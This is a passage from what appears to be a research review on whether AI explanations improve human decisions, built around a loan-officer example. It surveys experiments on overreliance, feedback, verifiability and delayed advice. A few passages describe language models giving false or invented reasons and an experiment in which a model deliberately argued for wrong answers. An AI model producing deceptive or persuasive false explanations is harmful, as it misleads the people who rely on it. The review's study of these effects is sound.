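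Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. For instance, a counterfactual might suit an officer looking for a decisive fact but slow down someone who has to sort pictures quickly. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't measure fit, so it remains a hypothesis.

Individual experiments have found both benefits and harm. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a certain level. Those who saw examples along with the system's advice were better at detecting its errors and performed better overall than those who saw only the advice. Bauer and colleagues used a task closer to the loan officer's job, in which participants decided whether to invest in borrowers who might not repay. The system predicted repayment and showed some participants how much each of the borrower's characteristics had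 contributed to the prediction. According to Haag's summary, these explanations changed how participants weighed the information, and sometimes led them to rely on wrong predictions and perform worse than people who saw only the predictions.

Such cases seem to be exceptions. When Haag removed the five most unusual results from the comparison of explained with unexplained advice, the average effect barely changed, but most of the variation between experiments disappeared. So in most of the experiments, explanations made little difference either way.

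The average may also understate the benefit of explanations, because some of the "unexplained" advice included a confidence score, which may already have given participants part of that benefit. Most of the experiments didn't report how valid their explanations were, so Haag couldn't test whether valid explanations help more than invalid ones. The small average gain therefore shows that people have benefited little from the mixture of explanations researchers have tried, but not that faithful explanations are useless to decision-makers.

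### People with advice against the system alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) mainly examines whether people and AI systems achieve synergy. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a single comparison expressed as *g*, and one experiment can supply several.

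On average, people working with AI systems did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). If accuracy were the only aim, it would usually have been better to leave the decision to the stronger of the two.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in human-AI synergy between conditions with and without explanations. Showing the system's confidence made no significant difference either.

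It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the system, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the system was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments illustrates this well because it used the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate systems for different tasks:

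| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. A person who knows birds can see when the system has confused two species, but someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling it. If they are right, an explanation would have to give people who are worse at the task than the system enough knowledge to recognise its mistakes. A list of highlighted words is unlikely to do that.

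Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was negative when participants chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), while the estimate was positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance, because it was based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

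Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to dividing the work, so that the system does only the parts at which it is clearly better. That advice may go too far. They acknowledge that explanations might work only in combination with other conditions, and that they had too few studies to detect this. The average effect could also be zero because explanations helped in some settings and harmed in others.

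### Explanations with and without feedback

One such condition might be outcome feedback, in which participants learn the right answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that earlier experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They examined how the same 74 studies were designed. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice and without finding out whether they were right.

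An explanation is hard to use without feedback. Suppose an officer sees that the network often cites a recent change of address. Without learning the outcomes, the officer can't tell whether recommendations based on this reason tend to be right. An officer who gets feedback might notice after twenty cases that the network is usually wrong about people who moved for a new job, and then treat the explanation as a warning. Feedback could also answer part of Hullman and colleagues' objection that participants often lack the information they need to find the best decision, since it lets them see how often the system is right.

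Berger and colleagues estimated synergy separately for studies with and without feedback:

| | Estimated synergy (*g*) | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies, no feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 272 |
| All studies, feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 98 |
| With explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| With explanations, feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

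When people received explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse with the system than the better of the two would have done alone. When they received both, the estimated effect was positive, but its interval extends from a small loss to a medium-sized gain, so the data don't establish that people and systems do better together than the better of the two does alone.

The estimate is uncertain partly because it depends on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. These 24 also aren't independent. Only four of the ten studies with feedback that Berger and colleagues list used explanations, and results from the same study share its task, participants and flaws.

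The evidence that feedback makes a difference is stronger than the evidence that it leads to synergy. Among studies with explanations, the estimated difference between those with and without feedback was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94), with a 97% probability under the statistical model that the difference was positive. Studies without explanations showed no evidence that feedback mattered.

Even so, the comparison is correlational. None of the 74 studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to receive none, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. For example, if their systems were no better than the participants, synergy would have been easier to achieve, and the comparison would overstate the effect of feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for each factor in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of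 the effects stayed the same. Any one of these factors is therefore less likely to explain the result, but a combination of them could, as could a factor nobody recorded.

Bansal and colleagues' experiment is one of the four studies that combined explanations with feedback, and it complicates the optimistic interpretation. Its participants achieved synergy, but explanations didn't increase it, even though everyone was told the right answers. The experiment shows that feedback isn't always enough to make explanations useful, though it doesn't show what would have happened without feedback. Much of the positive estimate may come from tasks on which people would have done just as well with unexplained advice.

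The best test would assign officers at random to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. If explanations need feedback to work, they should help the officers who receive feedback more than those who don't. The researchers should also report later decisions separately, because an average over a whole session includes decisions made before people have learned anything. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of the system changed from case to case. In three datasets that recorded individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with a more accurate system, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

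Haag's meta-analysis also excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after they had decided, as preparation for later cases, so it doesn't show how much loan officers might learn from explanations over months of work. Learning is difficult in lending, however, because borrowers take years to repay and the bank never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. A bank could avoid the delay by letting officers practise on old loans with known outcomes, though these would include only applicants it had approved.

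### Doctors and other clinicians

Most participants in these experiments were not experts in the task. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants, in which health professionals used AI advice in their own field. Nineteen of the studies examined explanations, and 13 of these measured clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

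This count of studies doesn't measure the size of the effect, and a study that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. The reviewers also defined explanations broadly, as anything the researchers intended to explain, support or clarify the system's decisions. Still, the results are about as mixed as those for laypeople, so professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that explanations will help.

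The review partly supports Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In three studies, clinicians who were given explanations were more likely to accept wrong advice. But in two others, explanations reduced their trust in the system when its advice was wrong, and in two they improved performance by increasing acceptance of correct advice. With so few studies, it is hard to tell which conditions explain the different results.

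Expertise may be one of them. In one study, when the system's recommendation was uncertain, explanations helped experts but didn't help less experienced clinicians. Perhaps only the experts knew enough to check the explanations. In two other studies, which weren't specifically about explanations, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. But experts also tended to trust AI less in general, so they may sometimes have ignored wrong advice without recognising that it was wrong.

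These studies are only slightly closer to real work than an online experiment with beer reviews. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings, 12 used simulated systems whose advice the researchers had written or controlled, and just one followed clinicians' decisions over time. None gave the clinicians feedback on their performance, so the review provides no evidence on whether explanations need feedback to be useful.

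### Do the results apply to language models?

The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis ended in June 2023, and most of the AI systems tested offered a choice between fixed options. Language models are more capable than those systems, and people can question them. A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis.

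On average, people with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Vaccaro and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that generative AI might be a promising route to synergy, because results had looked more favourable for creative tasks than for decisions, but two years later there was still no synergy on average.

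Explanations may have helped in one respect, since the improvement over people working alone was larger when the AI system gave an explanation. But this compares people who had AI explanations with people who had no AI, not with people who had the same AI without explanations. The experiments with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they call these results exploratory. They report the association only for gains over people alone, not for synergy.

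There are other reasons to treat the figures as provisional. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. When an agent built on another company's model checked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on the full text. It found no errors in the extracted figures. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. The estimate of synergy comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI on its own.

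People working with an AI system can do worse than the system alone, even when they can talk to it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, cited by Jackson and colleagues, some doctors had access to a chatbot for a set of diagnostic problems. They could ask it to justify any diagnosis, but they did no better than doctors without it, and the chatbot alone outperformed both groups.

Two of the older findings therefore still seem to hold. Advice from a good system usually helps people, but when the system is better than they are, people with advice usually do worse than the system alone. That shortfall may become more common as models improve, because there will be more tasks on which the model is stronger and the person has little basis for correcting it.

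The small gain from adding explanations is a less reliable guide, because a language model's stated reasons differ from the explanations that Haag studied. An attribution only describes how a system used information that the officer already has. A language model can add new information, for instance that the applicant's employer pays its staff in two instalments, which makes the applicant's income look lower than it is. It can also answer the officer's questions, such as why it didn't recommend a smaller loan. Its explanations could therefore be more useful than a fixed chart. But its reasons may be false or leave out what decided the case, and it can mislead the officer with an invented fact, which a correctly calculated attribution can't do.

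Jackson and colleagues found only three studies of language models among their 45, so the clinical evidence can't show which of these possibilities is more common. Comparing explained with unexplained advice is also harder for a language model than for a scoring network, because a language model told to answer without reasoning may give a different and worse recommendation. Any improvement in the group shown explanations could then come from better advice instead of the explanation. In a fair experiment, the model would write its recommendation and reasons once for each case, and every officer would see the same recommendation, but only half would see the reasons. The experiment would also need cases in which the model is wrong, where an explanation could either alert the officer to the mistake or make it harder to see.

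## Why can an explanation make a wrong recommendation more convincing?

Suppose a customer agreed with the bank to skip two loan payments while she was on parental leave. The network counts them as missed payments and recommends refusal. A loan officer who sees only the recommendation may be puzzled, because the rest of the file looks good, and call her. If the screen adds that she missed payments in March and April, the officer checks the bank statement, finds no payments in those months, and signs the refusal. The explanation is faithful and the statement seems to confirm it, but the explanation removes the doubt that might have prompted the officer to call.

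Researchers have proposed several reasons why an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. People may assume a system is competent because it gives reasons, they may lack the knowledge to judge those reasons, or they may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. All three could be true of different people or tasks, but it matters which is most common because training, for example, helps people who don't know enough but does little for those who don't have time to check.

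### Reasons as a sign of competence

Someone who can explain a recommendation clearly usually knows the subject, so it is sensible to trust a colleague more after hearing good reasons. Suppose a colleague's recommendations are wrong 20% of the time, and the colleague can make a coherent case for 95% of the right ones but only 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, 84 will come with a coherent case, and 8 of those will be wrong. Hearing a coherent case therefore cuts the chance of an error from 20% to about 10%.

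A language model can make a coherent case for almost any recommendation. If it does so for 95% of its wrong recommendations too, the chance of an error after a coherent case is still 20%. An officer who judges the model by the standard that works for colleagues will think the chance is 10%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research in which even "placebic" explanations, which add no useful content, could increase people's trust.

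Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tested whether trust of this kind leads to mistakes. In their online experiment, 200 people classified prices with the help of an AI system, and some of them also saw feature attributions. The attributions made the system seem more transparent. Participants who saw it as more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to feel more strongly that the system, rather than they, was responsible for the decision. Those with more of this trust, or a stronger feeling that the system was responsible, were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice.

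But the attributions also had the opposite effect. Greater transparency went with fewer such mistakes once its link with trust and responsibility was taken into account. The same explanation may therefore help people examine advice while making them feel less need to do so. The evidence for the role of trust is weaker than the evidence that explanations raised it, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but couldn't randomly assign trust.

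Advice can produce false confidence even with little explanation. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments in which people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. People working alone were right 27.5% of the time, while those with access to the model were right 9.2% of the time. In the first experiment, access also reduced the share of questions people declined to answer from 36% to 6%. The experiments didn't compare advice with and without reasons, so they can't show how much an explanation adds to the effect.

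### Lacking the knowledge to judge

An explanation can also persuade people because they can't see what is wrong with it. A table of attributions looks much the same whether the network has judged an applicant well or badly, and it may take someone who knows a lot about lending to notice that a deduction is too large. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who knew more about cars overruled the system's wrong advice more often.

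Professional knowledge doesn't always help. In a study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written descriptions and chest X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. Seeing predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction, their accuracy was 9.1 points lower than without AI. The heat maps often highlighted irrelevant areas, which might have warned the clinicians, but the difference of about two points could easily have been due to chance.

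Explanations didn't make the biased advice more convincing in this study, but they didn't reliably protect clinicians against it either. The clinicians knew about pneumonia, but many probably knew much less about what a heat map should look like when a model is working properly.

### When checking costs too much

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a choice in which people weigh, often without realising it, the effort of checking a recommendation against what they expect to gain by checking.

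Some simple arithmetic shows how this works. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ the share of errors that a check would catch, and $L$ the cost of an error. A check is worth making only if its value exceeds its cost $c$:

$$p\times d\times L>c$$

Suppose advice is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each missed error loses the bank 50, in pounds or minutes of work. A check then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8. An officer will skip a check that takes 12 and make one that takes 5. If the bank improves the system until its advice is wrong only 5% of the time, a check saves an average of 2, and the officer will skip both.

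| Advice wrong | Errors a check catches | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Officer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 8 | 12 | Skip |
| 20% | 80% | 8 | 5 | Check |
| 5% | 80% | 2 | 5 | Skip |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 5 | Skip |

The last row represents an officer who knows too little to catch more than a fifth of the errors. The formula also covers misplaced trust. Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, but fluent reasons convince the officer that it is wrong only 5% of the time. The officer will then skip a check that costs 5 and is worth 8, because it seems to be worth only 2. A useful explanation reduces the cost of checking, for instance by naming the page of the bank statement that the officer should read.

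A choice that is sensible for the officer may still be bad for the applicant. Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, and a wrong refusal does 50 units of harm to the applicant but only 10 to the officer. A check that catches 80% of the errors is then worth 8 units to the applicant but only 1.6 to the officer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without them. In harder mazes, where finding the exit alone took much more effort than checking the explanation, explanations reduced overreliance. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for right ones, which suggests that overreliance is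 not simply a fixed bias.

Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of ingredients if they also have to guess the calories in each one and add them up.

This account is better at explaining why explanations fail to help than why they sometimes do harm. An officer who finds an explanation too much work to check can ignore it, and should then do no worse than an officer who never saw one. If people accept more wrong advice when they see explanations, the explanations must have changed what they believe about the advice or replaced a check they would otherwise have made.

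People also misjudge what explanations are worth. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could use an AI system's predictions of default. In one experiment, they undervalued explanations that would have improved their accuracy by adding to what they already knew. In another, explanations could reveal that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They did so less when Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details or presented the explanations as purely financial, which suggests they wanted to avoid an unwelcome discovery, not just to save effort.

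### Explanations that let people verify the answer

In 2017, Dan Weld hoped that people would question machines to expose their mistakes, but he later came to doubt most explanations. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this, although it may matter to developers looking for faults.

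They illustrate the argument with a maze. If a system's answer is only that the maze has a way out, a person can't verify it without solving the maze. If the system also draws a route, the person can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes where the route fails, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where finding a solution takes very long but checking one is quick. But a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

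Unlike the route through the maze, most explanations don't let the reader check the answer directly. If a system highlights the words that led it to classify a review as positive, the reader still has to judge whether the review is positive. According to Fok and Weld, people tend to feel that their view is confirmed when such an explanation matches their intuitions, and to explain away the difference when it doesn't.

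Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published experiments and classified them by whether the explanations allowed verification and whether people and systems achieved synergy:

| | Synergy | Synergy with or without explanations | No synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation doesn't allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The three results in the middle column look like counterexamples, and two of them come from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Fok and Weld reply that people in these experiments achieved synergy even when they saw only the system's recommendations and confidence scores, so it's unclear whether the explanations contributed anything. That is fair, but the almost perfect pattern may partly reflect how they classified the explanations. Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts. When the results were already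 known, Fok and Weld judged that the written reasons in one did not allow verification and that the interactive ones in the other did. A stronger test would have people classify the explanations without knowing the results.

The theory seems too pessimistic about lending if read strictly. It implies that no explanation could help a loan officer, because nobody can verify at the time of the decision whether an applicant would repay. But an officer who reads that the customer missed payments in March and April can ask her about them and learn of the agreement with the bank. The officer then knows that the recommendation depends on a mistake, though not whether she will repay. Fok and Weld can accommodate this, because they describe verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation may occasionally reveal faulty reasoning. However, the theory becomes harder to refute the more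 kinds of partial verification it allows.

Finding a fault in the reasoning also doesn't show that the recommendation is wrong. *When Should Humans Override AI*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which a system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. When the explanations highlighted words such as "he" and "she", participants suspected bias and overruled the system 4.5 percentage points more often than when the explanations highlighted words relevant to the job. Overruling it more often didn't make them more accurate. A biased system can still be right about a particular person, and the explanations didn't help participants tell when it was.

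Explanations can also make people less likely to follow a recommendation. MIT Sloan reports that employees who decided how to allocate a company's products accepted fewer suggestions from an algorithm with explicit rules than from one they couldn't interpret. When a suggestion from the algorithm with explicit rules surprised them, they tried to work out what had gone wrong and often overruled it because they believed they understood the algorithm. They may have trusted their own check too much, just as other people trust a fluent explanation too much.

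### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

A field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, a platform for social ventures, shows what can happen when people use a language model's reasons to make judgements that are hard to verify. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 real proposals for a competition on global health equity. The evaluators had to decide whether each proposal was good enough for the next round. There were three conditions:

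- no help from AI
- a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal
- the same kind of recommendation with written reasons

Each evaluator worked in two of the three conditions. Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had AI help, with or without written reasons. The written reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on an objective criterion. When it recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. This fits Fok and Weld's theory fairly well, because an evaluator can check a factual objection against the proposal but can't check a judgement of quality in the same way.

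Lane and colleagues found similar effects among the 72 experts and the 156 other evaluators, which counts against the idea that people are persuaded only because they know too little. However, the experts were MIT Solve employees, sponsors and reviewers, who didn't necessarily know the subject of each proposal. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more, a possible sign of checking, were more likely to overrule it, especially if they saw its reasons. Closer reading may have exposed mistakes, or people who already disagreed may have looked for grounds to say so.

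These figures show how often evaluators followed the advice, but not whether they were right to. Later versions of the paper compared the evaluators' decisions with experts' assessments. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with GPT-4's recommendation. They also made better decisions than evaluators without AI, but the written reasons did not improve their decisions further.

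The latest version is less favourable to explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations alone improved the decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they turned down more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which an evaluator recognises and rejects wrong advice. The researchers attribute this to persuasive text replacing independent verification.

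*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the results by the technology company Okoone, reports that evaluators without AI agreed with GPT-4 in 54% of cases, and both groups with AI agreed in roughly 75%. If these figures are right, the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators followed GPT-4 overall, but did change which recommendations evaluators followed.

In all versions, reasons made some recommendations more persuasive but never led to better decisions than recommendations alone. The versions differ on whether evaluators with reasons did better than evaluators without AI. The quality measure is also limited, because it depends on the opinions of four experts and nobody knows which rejected proposals would have succeeded. Banks likewise don't know which refused applicants would have repaid their loans. Persuasive reasons for rejection are therefore particularly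 risky, because a mistaken rejection may never be discovered.

### Accepting more advice without judging it better

In the used-car experiment, 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, using photographs and technical details from a German website. GPT-5.1 advised them on each car, and half the participants also saw a written explanation. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time, according to the judgement of three independent experts.

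Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results do not by themselves establish that explanations helped people to recognise good advice, even though people accepted more of it and corrected bad advice about as often as before.

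The researchers reject this conclusion. People who saw explanations overruled 37.7% of the wrong advice, so they accepted 62.3% of it, compared with 60.0% without explanations. Acceptance therefore rose by 4.7 percentage points for correct advice and by 2.3 points for wrong advice. Showing that people had become better at telling the two apart would require evidence of a larger increase for correct advice, but the difference between the increases could easily have arisen by chance. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so the experiment was also less likely to detect a change in how often people accepted wrong advice. The results don't rule out a small improvement in judgement, but a general tendency to follow the system more often explains them just as well.

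Following the system more often was useful in this experiment. Participants could have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation, but the most successful group scored 66.9%. Across all groups, people overruled correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

Half of the participants saw two additional verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but reduced corrections of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had no effect on participants' decisions. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, though the system was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A loan officer might likewise feel reassured when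 verdicts based on the bank statement and the application form both favour refusal, without considering that one model produced both.

### Incorrect and deceptive explanations

An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the recommendation is right. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2024), Spitzer and colleagues gave some participants correct advice with incorrect explanations. These participants learned flawed reasoning and did worse at the task, including after they stopped working with the system. If a bank's system recommends the right decisions but wrongly gives applicants' recent changes of address as the reason, the bank's officers may start to refuse people for moving house.

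Danry and colleagues tested deliberately misleading explanations in a 2025 experiment with about 1,200 people, who judged whether news headlines were true. A language model sometimes classified a headline wrongly and argued for the wrong answer. These explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and they made false headlines more believable than a wrong classification without an explanation did. People found the explanations less credible when the reasons didn't logically support the conclusion.

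This suggests that people can notice bad logic more easily than false facts, which they would need outside knowledge to detect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a similar finding, that inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. An inconsistent explanation may therefore help people notice that a recommendation is wrong. A loan officer would probably question a recommendation to refuse a loan if the explanation called the applicant's payment record spotless and then cited missed payments. A model that writes more consistently would leave out the contradiction but might still recommend refusal.

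## Which ways of presenting advice help people judge it better?

If reasons can persuade people to accept bad advice, a bank might do better to change how and when officers see the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first separated the effects of an AI system's answer and its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that required them to infer the missing picture in a grid. The students answered each puzzle first without help, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a few lines written by a language model.

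| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy but left confidence roughly unchanged. The explanation then raised confidence without improving accuracy. When the AI was wrong, about 34% of the students' answers were right both before and after the explanation. The sample is small, and the explanation always came last, when students had already considered the puzzle twice and may have had little interest in considering it again.

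Cohen and colleagues then compared several kinds of support, using 20 students for each kind and an AI that was right in six cases out of ten. On the visual puzzles, unaided students got 24.6% right, and those with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Nothing the researchers added to the AI's answer made a significant difference. Students who saw the AI's probability for each option did best. They corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a language model's explanation, but these differences could have been due to chance.

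On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the explanations by a language model were clearly the most useful addition:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
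| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the group of students shown the language model's explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60%. They accepted more good advice and also corrected more bad advice, which persuasion alone wouldn't explain, but they still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the experiment can't establish that students and AI together did better than either would alone.

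The difference between the tasks fits Fok and Weld's idea that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. A reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but note that the two experiments also differed in the AI models and the quality of the explanations. The probabilities were of little use on the LSAT questions because the model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

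They also calculated how many of the visual puzzles would have been answered correctly using the AI's answer whenever its top two options were far apart in probability, and the student's answer otherwise. The result was 69.5%, better than any group achieved. They calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so it needs testing on new participants. A bank could try the same idea by sending officers only the applications where the network's top two options are close in probability.

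### Deciding before seeing the advice

Accepting a recommendation is easier than working through the reasons for it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to counter this with *cognitive forcing*, a term from medicine for measures, such as checklists and pauses, that interrupt quick judgements. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

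Participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately in the ordinary designs, but in the forcing designs they first had to give an answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The table gives the share of meals for which participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Explained suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
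| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. The three designs didn't differ significantly. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. A 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised it by nearly five, so participants probably made more mistakes on the meals where the AI was right.

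Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and the designs that reduced overreliance most tended to get the worst ratings. A bank that let its officers choose would therefore probably end up with the less protective screen. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved performance on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, only among people who enjoy demanding thinking. But both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient to remove.

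*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes the same trade-off in its review of earlier research, and warns that too much disruption can reduce performance. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) may have seen this effect in *Engaging with AI*, an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then received one of six kinds of support. Two of these were meant to prompt more thought. One had participants enter their own confidence, and the other asked them questions about the AI's suggestion. Neither improved accuracy significantly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra scrutiny may have lowered performance, but with 18 people for each kind of support this is a conjecture.

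Their experiment gives a clearer reason not to rely only on having people answer before they see the advice. All participants did so, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, they gave up 94 of the 203 answers they had initially got right.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed advice in three preregistered experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. None of the delayed designs led to significantly better performance than showing the advice immediately. When participants had to ask for advice, they did so in only 26.5% of cases, and were then more inclined to follow it.

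In the third experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. They were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance at the cost of more underreliance, but this experiment doesn't quite fit that description:

| Share of all decisions | Advice shown at once | Decide first, advice only on disagreement |
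|---|---|---|
| Person rejects a right prediction | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Person accepts wrong advice after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Person makes the AI's mistake unprompted | – | 1.9% |

People who decided first rejected fewer right predictions. They also accepted less of the wrong advice they saw, but sometimes they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no disagreement appeared on the screen and they didn't reconsider. As a result, their final answers matched the AI's mistakes more often (2.8% of decisions) than the answers of people who saw the advice at once. In the example of the hundred past loans, a design that depends on disagreement could not flag any of the eight cases that both the officer and the network got wrong.

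### Evidence for and against

A designer can also leave out the recommendation instead of delaying it. Miller argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that decision support doesn't need to include a recommendation. In his proposal, *evaluative AI*, the system may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which remaining option to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach of "recommend and defend", in which all the evidence shown supports the system's answer.

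*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) put the proposal into practice with a measure called *weight of evidence*. In its usual form, applied to a loan, this compares how common a fact is among borrowers who default with how common it is among those who repay:

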